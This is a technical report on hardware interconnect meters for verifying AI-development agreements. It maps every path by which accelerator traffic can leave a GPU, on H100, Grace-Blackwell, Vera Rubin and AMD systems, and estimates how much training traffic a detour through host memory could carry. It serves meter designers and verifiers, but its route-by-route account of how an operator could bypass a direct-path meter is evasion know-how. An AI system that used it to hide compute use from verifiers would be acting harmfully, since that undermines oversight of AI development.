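# Routing training traffic through host memory and PCIe, and what an accelerator interconnect meter must count

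## What an interconnect meter counts, and what a detour through the host is

An interconnect meter is a device or counter that records how many bytes an AI chip exchanges, so that an outside party can judge what the chip is used for. Researchers have proposed such meters, and related limits on bandwidth, to check agreements about AI. For example, a government or company might promise not to train a large new model, and the party checking the promise (the verifier) could measure traffic instead of inspecting code, data or the model itself. The proposal relies on the fact that training a large model across many chips requires far more traffic between them than answering users with a finished model.

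Accelerators are processors built for AI computation, such as NVIDIA's GPUs or Google's TPUs. An accelerator sits in a server alongside the host, which consists of a CPU, the CPU's memory, storage and network cards. Fast links connect the accelerators directly, and those links are the obvious place to put a meter. But data can also leave an accelerator through the host, and an operator (the party that runs the chips) could try to send training traffic that way.

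### Why training produces traffic

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts in steps. At each step, an accelerator runs some examples through the model and calculates a gradient, which has one number per parameter indicating how that parameter should change. To train faster, developers use data parallelism, which means running several copies of the model at once, each on different data. The accelerators must combine the copies' gradients before updating the parameters, or the copies would become different models. They do this with an all-reduce, which sums data held by many accelerators and gives each of them the result.

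A common method arranges the accelerators in a ring. Suppose accelerator A holds the gradient (1, 2, 3), B holds (4, 5, 6) and C holds (7, 8, 9). All three need the sum, (12, 15, 18). A sends its first number to B, B sends its second to C, and C sends its third to A. Each receiver adds the number to its own in that position. Each then passes the partial sum it has just formed to the next accelerator, which adds its own number. C now has the complete first sum, 12, while A has 15 and B has 18. Two more rounds carry these sums around the ring until every accelerator has all three. Each accelerator has sent four numbers to sum a three-number gradient.

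In general, N accelerators cut a gradient of S bytes into N pieces. They need N − 1 rounds to add the pieces up and another N − 1 to hand out the results, and in every round each accelerator sends one piece of S/N bytes. So:

bytes sent per accelerator = 2(N − 1)/N × S

With N = 3 and S = 3 numbers, this gives 4, as above. Each accelerator also receives the same amount. As N grows, the figure approaches 2S, so enlarging an already large cluster adds little traffic per accelerator. A meter that adds both directions would then read close to 4S, so its specification must state which directions it counts.

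Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, compared the traffic needed for training with the traffic needed to serve users. They used Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, which Meta trained in copies spread over 128 NVIDIA H100 accelerators each. At two bytes per parameter, the gradient is about 810 GB. A training step took about 6.2 seconds, so each copy would have to send and receive roughly 131 GB per second. If the same 128 accelerators only read and wrote text for users, they would need about 85 KB per second for incoming tokens (word fragments), which is about 1.5 million times less. Scher and Thiergart assumed that a central server collects the gradients and returns the average, so each copy sends and receives the full gradient once per step. That is a minimum, and a ring nearly doubles it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin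 (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, made a similar estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, and found a ratio of about 100,000.

These totals are for a whole copy of the model. When 810 GB is divided over 128 accelerators, the ring formula for large N gives about 12.7 GB sent per accelerator per step, or 2 GB per second. Ordinary server hardware can handle rates of that order, so a detour through the host deserves serious attention.

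Data parallelism is only one source of traffic. Tensor parallelism splits each layer of the model over several accelerators, which must then exchange intermediate results at every layer. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different accelerators, and each passes its results to the next. For models made of many specialised sub-networks, expert parallelism spreads the sub-networks over the accelerators and sends each token to the ones that will process it. Developers also use these three methods to run finished models that are too large for one chip. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that training and inference (running a finished model) both involve heavy communication within a group of dozens or low hundreds of accelerators, so heavy traffic within one group is weak evidence of training. Heavy traffic between groups is much stronger evidence, because inference doesn't exchange gradients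 between copies of the model.

### Two routes out of an accelerator

NVIDIA's NVLink connects GPUs within a server or rack at high speed. PCIe, the standard bus inside servers, connects the accelerators, network cards and storage to the CPU. In NVIDIA systems with a Grace CPU, a chip-to-chip (C2C) link replaces PCIe as the main connection between the CPU and the GPU. Large AI servers often have two kinds of network interface card (NIC). Compute NICs carry traffic between accelerators, while host NICs carry storage, management and user traffic.

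On NVIDIA's A100, an accelerator from 2020, NVLink is about ten times as fast as PCIe. Sarbakysh and Moskvin put the gap at roughly 20 times, but they compare about 32 GB per second in one direction over PCIe with about 600 GB per second over NVLink, which is NVIDIA's total for both directions.

In a direct transfer between two accelerators in the same server, one sends the data to the other over NVLink. Between servers, a compute NIC can read the data directly from the first accelerator's memory, and a second compute NIC can write it into the other accelerator's memory, without copying it to host memory at either end. NVIDIA calls this method GPUDirect RDMA.

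A host-staged transfer between servers goes as follows:

1. The first accelerator's data crosses PCIe into host memory.
2. A NIC, which can be an ordinary host NIC, takes the data from host memory and sends it over the network. If the software uses a socket, the operating system's normal network interface, the CPU also handles and copies the data on the way.
3. A NIC in the second server places the data in that server's host memory.
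4. The data crosses PCIe again, into the second accelerator.

Inside a single server the detour is shorter, because one accelerator's data goes into host memory and the other accelerator fetches it from there. In either case, the accelerators end up with the same numbers as after a direct transfer. The communication software normally picks the fastest available route, and it can go through host memory where no direct path exists.

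On most servers, a direct transfer between an accelerator and a compute NIC crosses PCIe, just as the detour through the host does, but it does not stop in host memory. A meter design that treats all PCIe traffic as detour traffic will therefore be wrong.

### Direct-path and whole-chip meters

A direct-path meter counts only traffic on the links between accelerators and direct transfers between an accelerator and a NIC. A whole-chip meter counts every byte that enters or leaves the accelerator package, through any interface.

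| Transfer | Direct-path meter | Whole-chip meter |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator to accelerator over NVLink | Counts it | Counts it |
| Accelerator to compute NIC, no copy in host memory | Counts it | Counts it |
| Accelerator to accelerator through host memory | Misses it | Counts it |
| Accelerator to network through host memory | Misses it | Counts it |
| Training data or model weights loaded from host memory | Leaves it out | Counts it |

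The whole-chip meter in the last row closes the gap at the accelerator, but its total also includes ordinary traffic unrelated to exchanging gradients. The verifier has to tell the two kinds of traffic apart.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 governance mechanisms, notes that the H100 already has performance counters for NVLink and PCIe bandwidth. Ansari rates this approach as the weakest against an operator who wants to cheat, because NVIDIA designed the counters for debugging and they are accessible through firmware interfaces. The closest published design to a whole-chip meter is FlexHEG, proposed by James Petrie and colleagues. It adds a second processor, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, that monitors all instructions and data transfers to and from the AI chip. According to Ansari, nobody has yet published how much passing all of a chip's traffic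 through such a processor would reduce performance.

### Where the idea comes from

Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit a 2024 RAND report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues with introducing interconnect limits as a verification tool. The report's "Fixed Set" is a group of chips with fast links to one another and only slow links to anything else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also describes an "adjustable cap". Under this cap, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of the chips it communicates with, and a regulator can raise or lower the number of chips it may communicate with or the total bandwidth. Ansari traces another version, which limits communication outside an authorised group of chips to 1 GB per second, to a request for comment from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.

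Scher and Thiergart moved the limit from the chip to the network equipment so that it could apply to chips already in use. In their example, 128 H100s form a "pod" with fast internal links and an external limit of 1 megabit per second in each direction. The limit assumes that training methods will improve. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo let each copy of the model take many steps before the copies synchronise. They assumed 100 times fewer exchanges and 100 times less data in each, which reduces the bandwidth needed to train Llama 405B from 131 GB per second to about 13 MB per second. They then set the limit about 100 times lower still, to make training impractically slow while leaving room for the 85 KB per second that inference needs.

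After those adjustments, training needs only about 150 times as much bandwidth as inference, down from the first ratio of 1.5 million. Scher and Thiergart call the numbers illustrative, and some of the inputs are weakly supported. The evidence for compressing gradients 100-fold, for example, came from fine-tuning an existing model, an easier case than training one from scratch.

A limit at the edge of a pod would also apply to host-staged traffic, as long as every cable out of the pod passes through the limiting equipment. Scher and Thiergart require this, and suggest a metal enclosure around each pod to block hidden radio links. A single 100-gigabit network card that bypassed the equipment could carry 100,000 times the permitted rate. The limit does not restrict traffic inside the pod, whether it travels over the accelerator interconnect or through the host.

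### Counting and capping

Most of this literature concerns caps, which limit how fast data can move and so make forbidden training slow. A count leaves the speed alone and gives the verifier a record to examine, in real time or months later. The two can share hardware, but an overlooked path affects them differently. Under a cap, the operator gains only the speed of that path, so a slow one may do little harm. A count misses every byte sent over the path, and even a slow path carries a lot of data in a month.

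Counting still has practical advantages. A strict cap gets in the way of normal work. Under the 1 megabit limit, loading the Llama model would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would have to allow occasional periods of full speed. A meter can let the transfer happen and record it. It also reveals less than a network tap, another proposed tool, because it needs to record only amounts and times, while a tap typically copies the content of messages for later analysis.

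As of early December 2026, no law or vendor policy appears to require a count or cap of this kind. Ansari reports that the governance limit in the Fixed Set proposal does not yet exist in hardware. The nearest US precedent was Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which asked cloud providers to report clusters above 10^20 operations per second with networking of 100 gigabits per second. The networking threshold was based on capacity rather than measured traffic, and a later order revoked the 2023 order in January 2025.

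Current US proposals are about where chips are, which doesn't show how many bytes a chip exchanged, or with what. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a mechanism for checking whether someone has diverted them to a prohibited destination. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a committee version from March 2026 in which periodic audits can meet this requirement. Congress was still considering chip-tracking bills on 3 December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). NVIDIA has taken a step on its own and will require certain cloud providers outside the US to use its location-tracking technology, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

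### The question to answer

O'Gara and colleagues warn that an operator could avoid links such as NVLink by moving data over PCIe to the CPU and using the CPU as a bridge to other accelerators. They expect this detour to slow training and suggest that adding delay to PCIe connections might further deter its use, but they give no figure for the slowdown.

The usefulness of a direct-path meter depends on how much the detour slows training. If the detour made training 100 times slower, the meter might be good enough, because few operators would accept the delay. If it added 10 per cent to training time, the meter would be close to useless against anyone determined to evade it. The operator can also choose which traffic to divert. Tensor-parallel traffic can stay on NVLink, where a large model also produces heavy traffic during inference. Only the gradients exchanged between copies of the model,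 which distinguish training from inference, need to go through the host.

Anyone designing or assessing a meter therefore has to establish how much training slows when some or all of its traffic passes through host memory and ordinary network cards, and which interfaces the meter must count to cover every such route.

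## Listing every path by which data leaves an accelerator

To map the paths, the designer starts at the accelerator package and lists every interface through which data can leave. The designer then follows each one from device to device until the route reaches another accelerator, a cable out of the server or a drive. The map records each link's speed in each direction. It also shows host memory, NICs and switches separately, because data can stop there or change route.

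Communication software determines which of the routes supported by the hardware training traffic takes. On NVIDIA machines that software is usually NCCL, NVIDIA's library for moving data between GPUs. In *Demystifying NCCL*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe the routes data can take in version 2.19.1. They expect the main mechanisms to last, although NVIDIA has since added routes for newer machines.

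### Following one block of gradient data

For large transfers, NCCL moves data in blocks of up to 512 KiB. In the Llama 405B example, each accelerator sends about 12.7 GB per training step, or about 24,000 full blocks. Suppose GPU A holds one of these blocks and GPU B needs it.

If both GPUs are in the same server, the block can go directly into B's memory over NVLink, sometimes through a small buffer that is also in GPU memory. In a server without NVLink, the block can go directly over PCIe, again without passing through host memory.

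The block can also go through shared host memory, an area that the programs controlling A and B can both open. NCCL takes this route when there is no direct one, and sometimes when the direct one is slow. Hu and colleagues give the example of two GPUs attached to different CPUs. CPUs are often bad at passing PCIe traffic straight from one GPU to another, but good at moving data into and out of memory.

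GPUDirect RDMA is the fastest route between servers. GPU A puts the block in a buffer in its own memory, and a program on the CPU tells the NIC that the block is ready. The NICs then move the block to the other server, so the CPU manages the transfer without handling the data. The NCCL version that Hu and colleagues studied uses this method only when the GPU and the NIC connect to the same PCIe switch.

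If the NIC can't reach GPU memory, NCCL puts the buffer in host memory, which makes the transfer host-staged. The block still passes through the two NICs and the network, so a meter on the network cable would count it either way.

The last route is the socket, which NCCL uses for NICs without RDMA. The buffers are again in host memory, but the CPU also handles the data.

In some servers with two CPUs, NCCL sends a block out through A's NIC and back in through B's NIC to avoid the connection between the CPUs. It can also pass a block through a neighbouring GPU to reach that GPU's NIC. A meter on the neighbour may then record bytes that the neighbour only relayed, so adding up all the meters' readings would count the same block more than once.

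The same gradient can also produce different byte counts on the same route. NCCL has a low-latency protocol for small messages that adds a 4-byte flag to every 4 bytes of data, which doubles the count. Some NVIDIA switches add up the gradients themselves, so each GPU doesn't have to pass partial sums around a ring. NVIDIA says this can cut all-reduce traffic by up to 50 per cent. The ring formula's figure of about 2S bytes is therefore an estimate of what a meter will read, and a verifier shouldn't treat it as a fixed signature of training.

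### Host memory as the standard fallback

Host staging needs no special software. NVIDIA's *Environment Variables*, a reference page for NCCL, describes shared host memory as the route between GPUs that cannot transfer data directly. If shared memory is also unavailable, NCCL uses the network, even between GPUs in the same server.

A transfer can be staged through host memory at one end and not the other. According to NVIDIA, NCCL sends from host memory by default on platforms without NVLink, because reading GPU memory directly is slightly slower on some of them. The receiving NIC may still write the same data directly into GPU memory.

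NCCL stages some data in host memory even on machines where every direct path is available. Its small-message protocol always puts the buffer there, because the CPU has to check flags in the buffer and reading them from GPU memory over PCIe would take too long. Hu and colleagues report that this protocol reaches 25 to 50 per cent of peak bandwidth, so NCCL reserves it for messages where latency matters more than bandwidth. Legitimate training runs will therefore still send some of their traffic through host memory.

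A few current machines have to route network traffic through host buffers. NVIDIA's *Enabling GPU Direct RDMA for DGX Spark Clustering* explains that the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work, does not support GPUDirect RDMA. Its CPU and GPU share one memory, but network cards cannot properly read the parts that the GPU normally reserves for itself. Without GPUDirect RDMA, NCCL normally sends from a host buffer.

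A verifier therefore can't treat host-staged traffic as evidence of evasion. An operator who wanted to evade a direct-path meter could also cite several ordinary reasons for it.

### An eight-GPU server with H100s

Shen, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *FlexLink*, describe the layout of servers with NVIDIA's H100 and its export version, the H800. FlexLink is software that sends traffic between GPUs over NVLink, PCIe and NICs at the same time, so its design depends on knowing which links are separate. The main routes are:

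- GPU → NVLink → another GPU
- GPU → PCIe switch → compute NIC → network
- GPU → PCIe switch → CPU and host memory → another GPU
- GPU → PCIe switch → CPU and host memory → compute NIC or host NIC → network
- GPU → PCIe switch → CPU and host memory → local drive

Every route except NVLink begins on the same PCIe link between the GPU and the switch. At the switch, the direct route to the compute NIC separates from the routes through the host. The PCIe link carries 64 GB per second in each direction, so the GPU can send no more than that over all of these routes combined.

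The compute NIC appears twice in the list because it can take data from GPU memory or from host memory. Its name reflects the server designer's intended use and doesn't restrict what passes through it. The same applies to the host NIC.

The H800 has the same PCIe speed as the H100, but its NVLink bandwidth is 200 GB per second in each direction instead of 450. NVLink is therefore about seven times as fast as PCIe on an H100, but only about three times as fast on an H800. An export rule that led to slower NVLink has made sending data through host memory relatively more attractive.

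### Grace-Blackwell systems

NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems connect 72 Blackwell GPUs in a rack by NVLink. The rack has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two of NVIDIA's Grace CPUs. The C2C link between the CPUs and GPUs lets a program read and write their memory as one pool.

The GB200 and GB300 differ in how they reach the network. A GB200 tray in NVIDIA's DGX version has four 400-gigabit-per-second ConnectX-7 compute NICs and two BlueField-3 cards for storage and management. The ConnectX-7s appear to connect to the Grace CPUs, which would mean that even a direct transfer from a GPU to a compute NIC crosses C2C. Two sources suggest this layout. Shen and colleagues list the GB200 among the machines where traffic to the CPU and to the NIC shares a link. NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.28.3* describes a route, now on by default for Grace-Blackwell, that reaches a neighbouring GPU's NIC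 over NVLink, C2C and PCIe. A designer should confirm the layout on the actual tray, because a meter that treats all C2C traffic as host traffic would misclassify the cluster's ordinary network traffic.

The GB300 has a more complicated arrangement, which NVIDIA calls Direct NIC. Its ConnectX-8 NICs run at 800 gigabits per second, but the Grace CPU has an older version of PCIe that limits each connection to 400. According to NVIDIA's *Enabling Fast Inference and Resilient Training with NCCL 2.27*, each ConnectX-8 therefore appears on two separate PCIe trees. One connects it straight to a GPU at full speed, while the other connects it to the CPU. The map has these main routes:

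- GPU → NVLink → any other GPU in the rack
- GPU → PCIe → ConnectX-8 → network
- GPU → C2C → Grace CPU and its memory → PCIe → ConnectX-8 → network
- GPU → C2C → Grace CPU and its memory → BlueField-3 → storage and outside networks
- GPU → C2C → Grace CPU and its memory → local drive

Direct and host-staged transfers leave the GPU through different interfaces here, but they can leave through the same NIC and cable. A meter that measures only the PCIe connection between the GPU and the NIC will miss all traffic on the third route.

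The same split appears in software. In the sample device listing in NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Testing*, each ConnectX-8 has one address on the same tree as its GPU and another on the CPU's side. Anyone checking a meter's coverage against a list of device addresses would have to include both. The same document refers to CPU ports "upstream of a GPU", which suggests that a GPU's PCIe tree also leads to the Grace CPU. The map should include that connection too, even if C2C normally carries the traffic between the two processors.

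The ConnectX-8 also contains a PCIe switch. NVIDIA says it routes traffic between GPUs, and between GPUs and the NIC, through a single device. Data can therefore pass through the chip to another part of the server without reaching a network port, and a counter on the port will not record it.

### Why the name of the C2C link matters

NVIDIA's full name for C2C is NVLink-C2C, but the company's specifications list it separately from the NVLink connections between GPUs. Engineers might therefore disagree about whether a rule that requires operators to count "NVLink and PCIe traffic" covers C2C. If the rule mentions only PCIe, the meter will miss the first part of the host route on a Grace-based machine, and may count the data only after it has left the CPU.

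If the NVLink total included C2C by accident, it would contain model weights, cached text and anything else that the GPU keeps in CPU memory, and the GPUs would seem to be exchanging more data than they are. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* adds that C2C joins the two halves of a GB200 tray, each of which has one CPU and two GPUs. A host-staged block going from one half to the other could cross C2C from the first GPU to its CPU, then to the other CPU, and then to the second GPU, so a total for all C2C links would count it three times.

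A whole-chip meter avoids the naming problem because its definition doesn't depend on what the manufacturer calls a link. It should still count each interface's traffic separately so that C2C traffic doesn't inflate the NVLink figure.

NVIDIA's *Coherent Driver-based Memory Management (CDMM)* describes a mode in which Linux treats GPU memory as part of the computer's ordinary memory, so programs can place data there using standard Linux functions. In this mode, a program on the CPU could read a gradient from GPU memory over C2C without giving the GPU a copy command. The transfer would not appear in a software log of copy commands, but a byte counter on the C2C link would record it.

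### Vera Rubin

In the next generation, NVIDIA pairs its Rubin GPUs with a new CPU called Vera, again with 72 GPUs in a rack. C2C and NVLink both double in speed, while the GPU's PCIe interface stays at 128 GB per second in each direction.

NVIDIA gives each Rubin GPU 1.6 terabits per second of network bandwidth through ConnectX-9 NICs. If that figure is for one direction, as is usual for network cards, it equals 200 GB per second, which is more than the GPU's PCIe interface can carry. To use all of that bandwidth, the GPU would have to send some data another way, most likely over C2C through the Vera CPU. On this machine too, C2C traffic may include direct transfers to a compute NIC as well as host-staged ones.

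The host link also depends on which server the chip is in. NVIDIA sells an eight-GPU Rubin system, the HGX Rubin NVL8, with either Vera or x86 CPUs. The x86 version presumably uses PCIe as its host link. So a verifier who knows only that an operator has Rubin GPUs doesn't know which interfaces to count.

### AMD systems

AMD's accelerators use Infinity Fabric links where NVIDIA's use NVLink. AMD's communication library, RCCL, otherwise works much like NCCL. *RCCL environment variables* lists the same families of routes: direct transfers between GPUs, shared host memory and the network. AMD also notes that the C2C route is specific to NVIDIA hardware.

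The notes on *RCCL* for users of LUMI, a supercomputer with AMD GPUs, describe four ways to connect a GPU and a NIC: through one PCIe switch, through several switches, through a CPU, or through two different CPUs. RCCL can use a direct transfer in all four. When the route includes a CPU, the transfer still counts as direct because the data goes through the CPU chip but does not have to stop in host memory. A designer who sees traffic arriving at the CPU therefore can't assume that it is host-staged.

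A general map for an AMD server therefore looks like this:

- GPU → Infinity Fabric → another GPU
- GPU → PCIe switch or CPU → compute NIC → network
- GPU → host memory → another GPU
- GPU → host memory → any NIC → network
- GPU → host memory → local drive

A rule that named NVLink would miss the first route entirely, even though it is the most obvious one for a meter to count.

### Storage and management ports

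Every AI server has storage connections, because training data, saved copies of the model and log files all pass through storage. Data normally moves between the GPU and storage through host memory, but NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA and GPUDirect Storage* describes a way to move it directly between GPU memory and a drive, either in the server or elsewhere on the network. One server could write a gradient to shared storage and another could read it. The delay would make this a poor way to exchange gradients at every step, but it would matter less with low-communication training.

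A transfer to remote storage goes from the GPU to a NIC, so a direct-path meter may count it, depending on whether the meter covers the storage NICs or only the compute NICs. The meter would miss a transfer to a local drive, which involves no NIC. The server could later send the file from the drive through a host NIC. The GB300 tray described in NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* has five drives, one for the operating system and four that typically serve as a fast local cache.

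Management connections also belong on the map. NVIDIA's *Understanding Your Grace-Blackwell Systems* lists several networks in a GB200 rack besides the one for traffic between GPUs:

- The BlueField-3 cards connect each tray to outside networks and remote storage through 400-gigabit ports.
- The same cards connect it to the rack's management network through 200-gigabit ports.
- Each tray has 1- or 10-gigabit ports through which its operating system can communicate, mainly for setup and debugging.
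- A separate network connects the management controllers, small computers that can start, stop and monitor the trays.

Ordinary training software may try to use such a port. On LUMI, RCCL tries the management network by default, and users have to direct it to the fast network. The controllers' network is harder to use for training because data would first have to move from the server into the controller.

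Even a port of 1 gigabit per second can carry 324 TB in 30 days, about 400 times the 810 GB gradient of Llama 405B. A verifier therefore has to list slow ports too, and can either have them metered or check that nothing is plugged into them.

### The speed of each path

The table below gives maximum link speeds in one direction, in GB per second. Real transfers are slower. The figures are for one GPU, except in the last three rows, which describe equipment that several GPUs share.

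| Path | H100 server | GB200 | GB300 | Vera Rubin | Does a direct-path meter count it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink to another GPU | 450 | 900 | 900 | 1,800 | Yes |
| The GPU's PCIe interface | 64 | 128, if connected | 128 | 128 | Only direct transfers to a NIC or another GPU |
| C2C to the CPU | None | 225 to 450 | 225 to 450 | 450 to 900 | Only direct transfers to a NIC |
| Compute NIC, from GPU memory | 50 | 50 | 100 | 200 | Yes |
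| Compute NIC, from host memory | Up to 50 | Up to 50 | Up to 50 | Up to 200 | No |
| Host NICs, from host memory | Varies | Up to 100 per tray | 50 to 60 per tray | 100 per BlueField-4 card | No |
| Operating-system or management port | Varies | 0.125 to 1.25 | 0.125 | Varies | No |
| Local drives | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies | No |

Manufacturers often quote bandwidth for NVLink, C2C and PCIe as the sum of both directions, so the table halves those figures to give one-way bandwidth. Network speeds normally refer to one direction already. Shen and colleagues publish a similar comparison but sum both directions throughout, including for the NICs.

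Two of their GB200 figures also differ from NVIDIA's. They give the network bandwidth as 1,600 gigabits per second for both directions combined, or 800 each way, while NVIDIA's DGX GB200 has one 400-gigabit compute NIC per GPU. Other GB200 configurations may have faster NICs. They give the C2C bandwidth as 400 gigabytes per second for both directions combined, while NVIDIA gives 900.

NVIDIA's figure is ambiguous, because NVIDIA also describes 900 GB per second as the speed of the connection between one Grace CPU and two GPUs. If each GPU has a full link to itself, it can send 450 GB per second to the CPU. If the two share the link, each can send 225 GB per second when both are sending, which is close to FlexLink's 200. The table gives the full range, and does the same for Vera Rubin because the same ambiguity applies.

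On either reading, the gap between NVLink and the host link has narrowed considerably. NVLink is about seven times as fast as the host link in an H100 server, but only two to four times as fast in the Grace-Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems. The difference can be smaller still for traffic between servers. A GB300's compute NIC can send at 100 GB per second from GPU memory and at up to 50 GB per second from host memory, so the link speeds alone would allow a detour through host memory at half the direct rate.

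## Estimating how much traffic the host path can carry

Link speeds alone overstate what a host-staged path can carry, because the data also has to pass through host memory and sometimes through the CPU. In a long transfer, the slowest part sets the speed of the whole path, and the faster parts spend some of their time waiting. For a staged path between servers, the designer needs the speed of four parts:

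- the accelerator's link to the host
- host memory
- the CPU, if it handles the data itself
- the NIC

In an H100 server, the GPU's PCIe link carries 64 GB per second in each direction and the compute NIC carries 50. These speeds alone don't show which part limits traffic, because data can cross the same link more than once and the designer must count each crossing. The GPU and its compute NIC typically share a PCIe switch, and another PCIe link connects that switch to the CPU. Outgoing data crosses this link once on its way up to host memory and again on its way down to the NIC. Incoming data also crosses it twice on its way from the NIC to the GPU.

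If the GPU sends and receives at the same rate, each direction of the switch's link carries twice that rate. A link that carries 64 GB per second in each direction and serves one GPU therefore limits that GPU to 32 GB per second each way. If two GPUs and their NICs share the link, each GPU gets 16 GB per second each way. If the host NIC is attached directly to the CPU instead, data crosses the switch's link only once.

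### Pipelining the copies

The slowest-part rule assumes that all the parts work at the same time, but in the simplest form of staging they work one after another. *Exhibiting GPU-Centric Communications* (Namashivayam, 2025) describes how the CPU waits for the GPU to finish computing, orders a copy into host memory, and waits for the copy to complete before starting the network transfer.

Suppose a GPU sends 1 GB to a GPU in another server. The copy into host memory, the network transfer and the copy out of host memory each run at 50 GB per second, so each takes 20 milliseconds. If these steps run one after another, they take 60 milliseconds in total, and the path carries about 17 GB per second.

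Pipelining removes most of this loss. The software splits the data into blocks, and the GPU copies the second block into host memory while the NIC sends the first. With 512 KiB blocks, each stage takes about 10 microseconds per block. The last block arrives just over 20 milliseconds after the start, so the path again carries almost 50 GB per second.

Supercomputing software already used pipelined staging before NICs could read GPU memory directly, according to *The Landscape of GPU-Centric Communication* (Unat, Turimbetov and colleagues, 2024). NCCL also uses it and divides a large transfer into parallel channels. Hu and colleagues found that each channel's buffer normally has eight slots, so up to eight blocks per channel can be at different stages at once.

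Pipelined copies still use memory bandwidth and processor time. *StrataCL* (2026) reports the effect on a cluster of NPUs, another kind of accelerator, where the communication library copies data through an intermediate buffer. In an all-gather, which collects pieces of data from all the accelerators and gives each of them the full set, removing those copies raised bandwidth by more than 30 per cent for transfers above 8 MiB. In a training test, overlapping communication with computation cut the time per step by 26 per cent with the copies and by 31 per cent without them. The buffers in these tests were in the accelerators' own fast memory, so copies through slower host memory could reduce performance more.

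### Delay and bandwidth

A standard estimate of transfer time has two terms:

transfer time = (number of steps × delay per step) + (bytes ÷ bandwidth)

The delay is the fixed time a step takes, however little data it moves. *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured both terms for direct transfers between servers with NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Writing 512 bytes into the memory of a GPU in another server took 20.4 microseconds, and writing 64 KiB, 128 times as much, took 22.1 microseconds. Almost all of the time for the 64 KiB write was delay, because a 50 GB per second NIC can send that much data in 1.3 microseconds.

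For large transfers, the same servers reached about 49 GB per second on a 50 GB per second NIC. The 49 GB per second figure is the direct-path baseline for staging. With a delay of 20 microseconds, the delay and the transfer time are equal at 1 MB, and bandwidth matters more for larger transfers.

Other measurements also show that a link's rated speed is a poor guide to how it handles small messages. *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL* (2025) reports round trips of 16 to 24 microseconds for messages of up to 128 bytes between H100s, depending on the method. For large messages, all the methods ran at about the same speed. In *Move the Query, Not the Cache*, Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) sent the same small request over five kinds of connection, from PCIe to NVLink to a network between servers, and each took 31 to 48 microseconds. The request used only about 21 GB per second of the NVLink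 connection's rated 900.

Having the CPU start a transfer may add delay even when the data doesn't touch host memory, but the evidence is mixed. One of the fastest methods in the H100 round-trip tests used the CPU to start transfers. But Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues found that fetches of about 2 KB took 40 per cent longer when they went through the CPU than when the GPU instructed the NIC.

Pipelining can't hide the delay when each step depends on the one before. In a ring all-reduce, an accelerator can't pass on a partial sum until it has received one. Suppose 128 copies of Llama 405B exchange gradients in a ring, so that each accelerator sends about 12.7 GB over 254 steps:

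- At 49 GB per second, moving the data takes about 260 milliseconds.
- At 20 microseconds per step, the delays add about 5 milliseconds.

NCCL's delays would be longer than this because its buffers are too small for the whole gradient. It repeats the ring in several rounds, and Hu and colleagues found that each round must finish before the next begins. Ten rounds would bring the delay to about 50 milliseconds. If staging doubled the delay per step, it would add another 50 milliseconds, or about a fifth of the time needed to move the data, so bandwidth would still matter more than delay for gradients.

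Tensor parallelism, by contrast, needs many small exchanges. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (Bhimani, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two GPUs sharing Llama 3.1 8B to generate text for one user. They need two all-reduces per layer for every token, each on only 8 KiB of data. A 50 GB per second NIC could send that in 0.16 microseconds, so latency accounts for nearly all the time each all-reduce takes.

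The formula gives only a first estimate. Hu and colleagues considered using a similar formula to describe NCCL's speed but decided against it because too many other factors affect the speed, including how the GPUs are spread over the servers.

### The limit set by host memory

Host memory handles every staged byte twice. When a GPU sends a byte, the GPU writes it into host memory and the NIC reads it out. When a byte arrives, the NIC writes it and the GPU reads it. Suppose each of the eight GPUs in a server sends and receives 50 GB per second, the full speed of its compute NIC:

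8 GPUs × 2 directions × 2 memory operations × 50 GB per second = 1,600 GB per second

A server with two CPUs might have 24 channels of DDR5-4800 memory. Each channel moves 8 bytes at a time, 4.8 billion times a second, which is 38.4 GB per second. All 24 together peak at about 922 GB per second, shared between reads and writes. Dividing by the 32 operations above (8 × 2 × 2) gives the limit for each GPU:

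922 ÷ 32 ≈ 29 GB per second in each direction

This is a little under 60 per cent of the direct rate. It is also a theoretical peak that real programs don't reach. At 80 per cent of the peak, for instance, each GPU would have 23 GB per second.

The limit depends heavily on the server. It falls to about 19 GB per second with 16 channels of the same memory and rises to about 38 GB per second with 24 channels of DDR5-6400. On Grace-Blackwell systems, each CPU serves two GPUs instead of four, so staging at 50 GB per second in each direction would need 400 GB per second of memory bandwidth per CPU, half as much as in the eight-GPU server.

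Transfers within one server need less memory bandwidth, because the sending GPU writes the data to host memory once and the receiving GPU reads it once. The 24-channel server could then support about 58 GB per second per GPU, close to the speed of the GPU's PCIe link.

CPU caches can ease the limit between servers. A cache is a small, fast memory inside the CPU, and some CPUs let PCIe devices write incoming data straight into it. If the next device reads the data soon enough, the data may not have to go to the memory chips and back.

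NCCL's buffers suit this arrangement because the library reuses the same slots. But each channel's buffer for large transfers takes 4 MiB. If eight GPUs used eight channels each, their sending buffers alone would take 256 MiB, which may not fit in the part of the cache open to devices, so the designer has to measure the benefit on the actual server. Even if the cache absorbed all the staged traffic, another part of the path, such as the NIC or the switch's link to the CPU, would become the bottleneck.

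The capacity can also be lower in a server with two CPUs. Each CPU has its own share of the memory, so data may have to cross from one CPU to the other. Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues found that this made a fetch over PCIe about 36 per cent slower.

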